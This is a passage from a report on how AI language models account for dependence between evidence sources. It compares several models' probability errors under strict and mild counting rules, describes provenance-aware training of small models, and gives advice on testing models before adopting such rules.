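| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 0.044 | 0 → 0.023 | 0 → 0.012 | 0 → 0 |
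| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.031 → 0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 → 0.065 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.043 → 0.038 | 0.029 → 0.026 |

Opus and Sol got worse because they followed the instruction on every problem. They had already weighed the evidence correctly, so the rule's full error carried over into their answers. When the reports were independent, the instruction made them ignore four good observations out of six. If all six were 1 and the prior was even, they had to answer 0.78 instead of 0.98. A decision maker who picked the state each model rated more probable would have been right 7 percentage points less often.

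Haiku followed the rule almost as consistently. The instruction removed nearly all of its error when the reports were copies, because the rule was exactly right there and Haiku's usual overcounting was badly wrong, but tripled its error when the reports were independent. Luna gave the rule's answer on only one of the 415 problems where that answer differed from the prior, yet it improved at a dependence of 0. The instruction seems to have moved its answers away from the prior, and its gains at the other levels could be due to chance. Checking whether a model follows a rule is therefore a poor way to judge whether the rule helps.

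A milder note told the models that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source count according to how they arose, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This note did almost no harm, with the largest average loss for any model at any level being 0.0002. But with copies, it lowered Haiku's error by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict rule. Listing the reports under source headings made little difference on average.

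These results depend on unusually complete information. The prompt stated each report's reliability, the exact dependence, how the reports arose and which ones shared a source. An analyst who reads ten articles about a flood has none of these numbers. With full information, Opus and Sol both came within 0.001 of the correct probability on all 998 problems. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact dependence with one of four verbal levels and withheld the related figures, Opus was that close on 319 problems and Sol on 435. Both still did fairly well. At a dependence of 0.3, for example, Opus gave agreeing sources a weight of 1.86 instead of the correct 1.70. The runs with verbal levels took place later, and for Opus through a different service, so the missing numbers may not explain the whole drop. The experiment shows that strong models can do the arithmetic of dependence, but not that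 they can estimate the dependence from articles.

### Training a model to follow provenance

A weaker model can learn to treat copies differently from new observations. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two models of about 4 billion parameters on invented reports linked to the reports they came from. The training compared related prompts and penalised a model for changing its probability when a report merely relayed an old one. It also penalised a model for changing its probability by the wrong amount when a new observation followed a string of relays. The second penalty matters because a model could avoid the first by ignoring all new reports.

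For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same models only on the correct probabilities for individual prompts. After eight relays of old evidence, Qwen3-4B's log-odds had drifted by 1.01 on average, enough to turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.73. With the new training, the drift was 0.09, which would turn 0.50 into 0.52. The error in its response to new evidence also fell by 41%. The other model, Phi-4-mini, improved by similar amounts.

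In the most direct test, two reports had the same author and content, but the links marked one as a relay and the other as a new observation. Qwen's responses to the two should differ by a known amount. They differed by 3% of that amount after ordinary training and by 78% after the new training.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the new method also gave the models more versions of each problem. Both models became less accurate overall when the priors and the sources' track records took values that had not occurred in training. The training also assumes that the links are correct, so a model that has learned to rely on them would presumably give full weight to a copy mislabelled as a new observation. Opus and Sol handled a similar task without special training, so this approach is most useful for small models that an organisation runs itself.

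### Measuring the model before choosing a rule

Shao and colleagues recommend testing how a model weighs evidence on its own before giving it any counting rule. An organisation with past cases whose outcomes are known can run each one with and without the rule and compare the Brier scores. This works even if nobody knows how dependent the reports were or what the correct probabilities were. It takes a fair number of cases because outcomes are partly luck. If the model's probabilities with and without the rule typically differ by 0.2 and the correct probability is 0.78, measuring the difference in Brier score to within 0.03 takes about 120 cases.

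An organisation without such cases can use invented problems like those of Shao and colleagues, provided it can estimate how reliable and how dependent its sources are. It can then calculate each rule's error in advance and drop the rules that do badly at its usual level of dependence. A model whose own error is lower than a rule's will do worse if it follows that rule faithfully. The remaining rules still need a trial run, because models don't always follow them. Shao and colleagues also tested two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, with a slightly different prompt. Qwen improved at a dependence of 0, although its own error was lower than the rule's, and Gemma got worse at 0.3, although its own error was higher than the rule's.

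The effect of the strict rule depends as much on the mix of cases as on the model. Haiku loses 0.0295 from the rule when reports are independent and gains 0.0302 when they are copies. For an organisation with only these two kinds of case, the rule would help overall only if at least about half of the cases involved copies. A provenance record that identifies the copies would let the software apply the rule to those cases alone.

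The results favour giving a model like Opus or Sol the provenance of the sources and an estimate of their dependence, without a fixed rule. A model like Haiku overcounts known copies even when the prompt identifies them, so it benefits from software that removes them first, as the filter for news articles does. A model like Luna hardly responds to the evidence, so a formula outside the model is probably better. If nobody can estimate the dependence, a cautious rule modelled on covariance intersection at least prevents copies from raising the stated confidence, though it also ignores some real confirmation.

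Any of these choices needs retesting when the model or the prompt changes. In a later run, Shao and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to answer without showing their reasoning. Haiku's average output fell from 189 tokens (short pieces of text) to 15, and out of 998 answers, those within 0.001 of the correct probability fell from 375 to 75.
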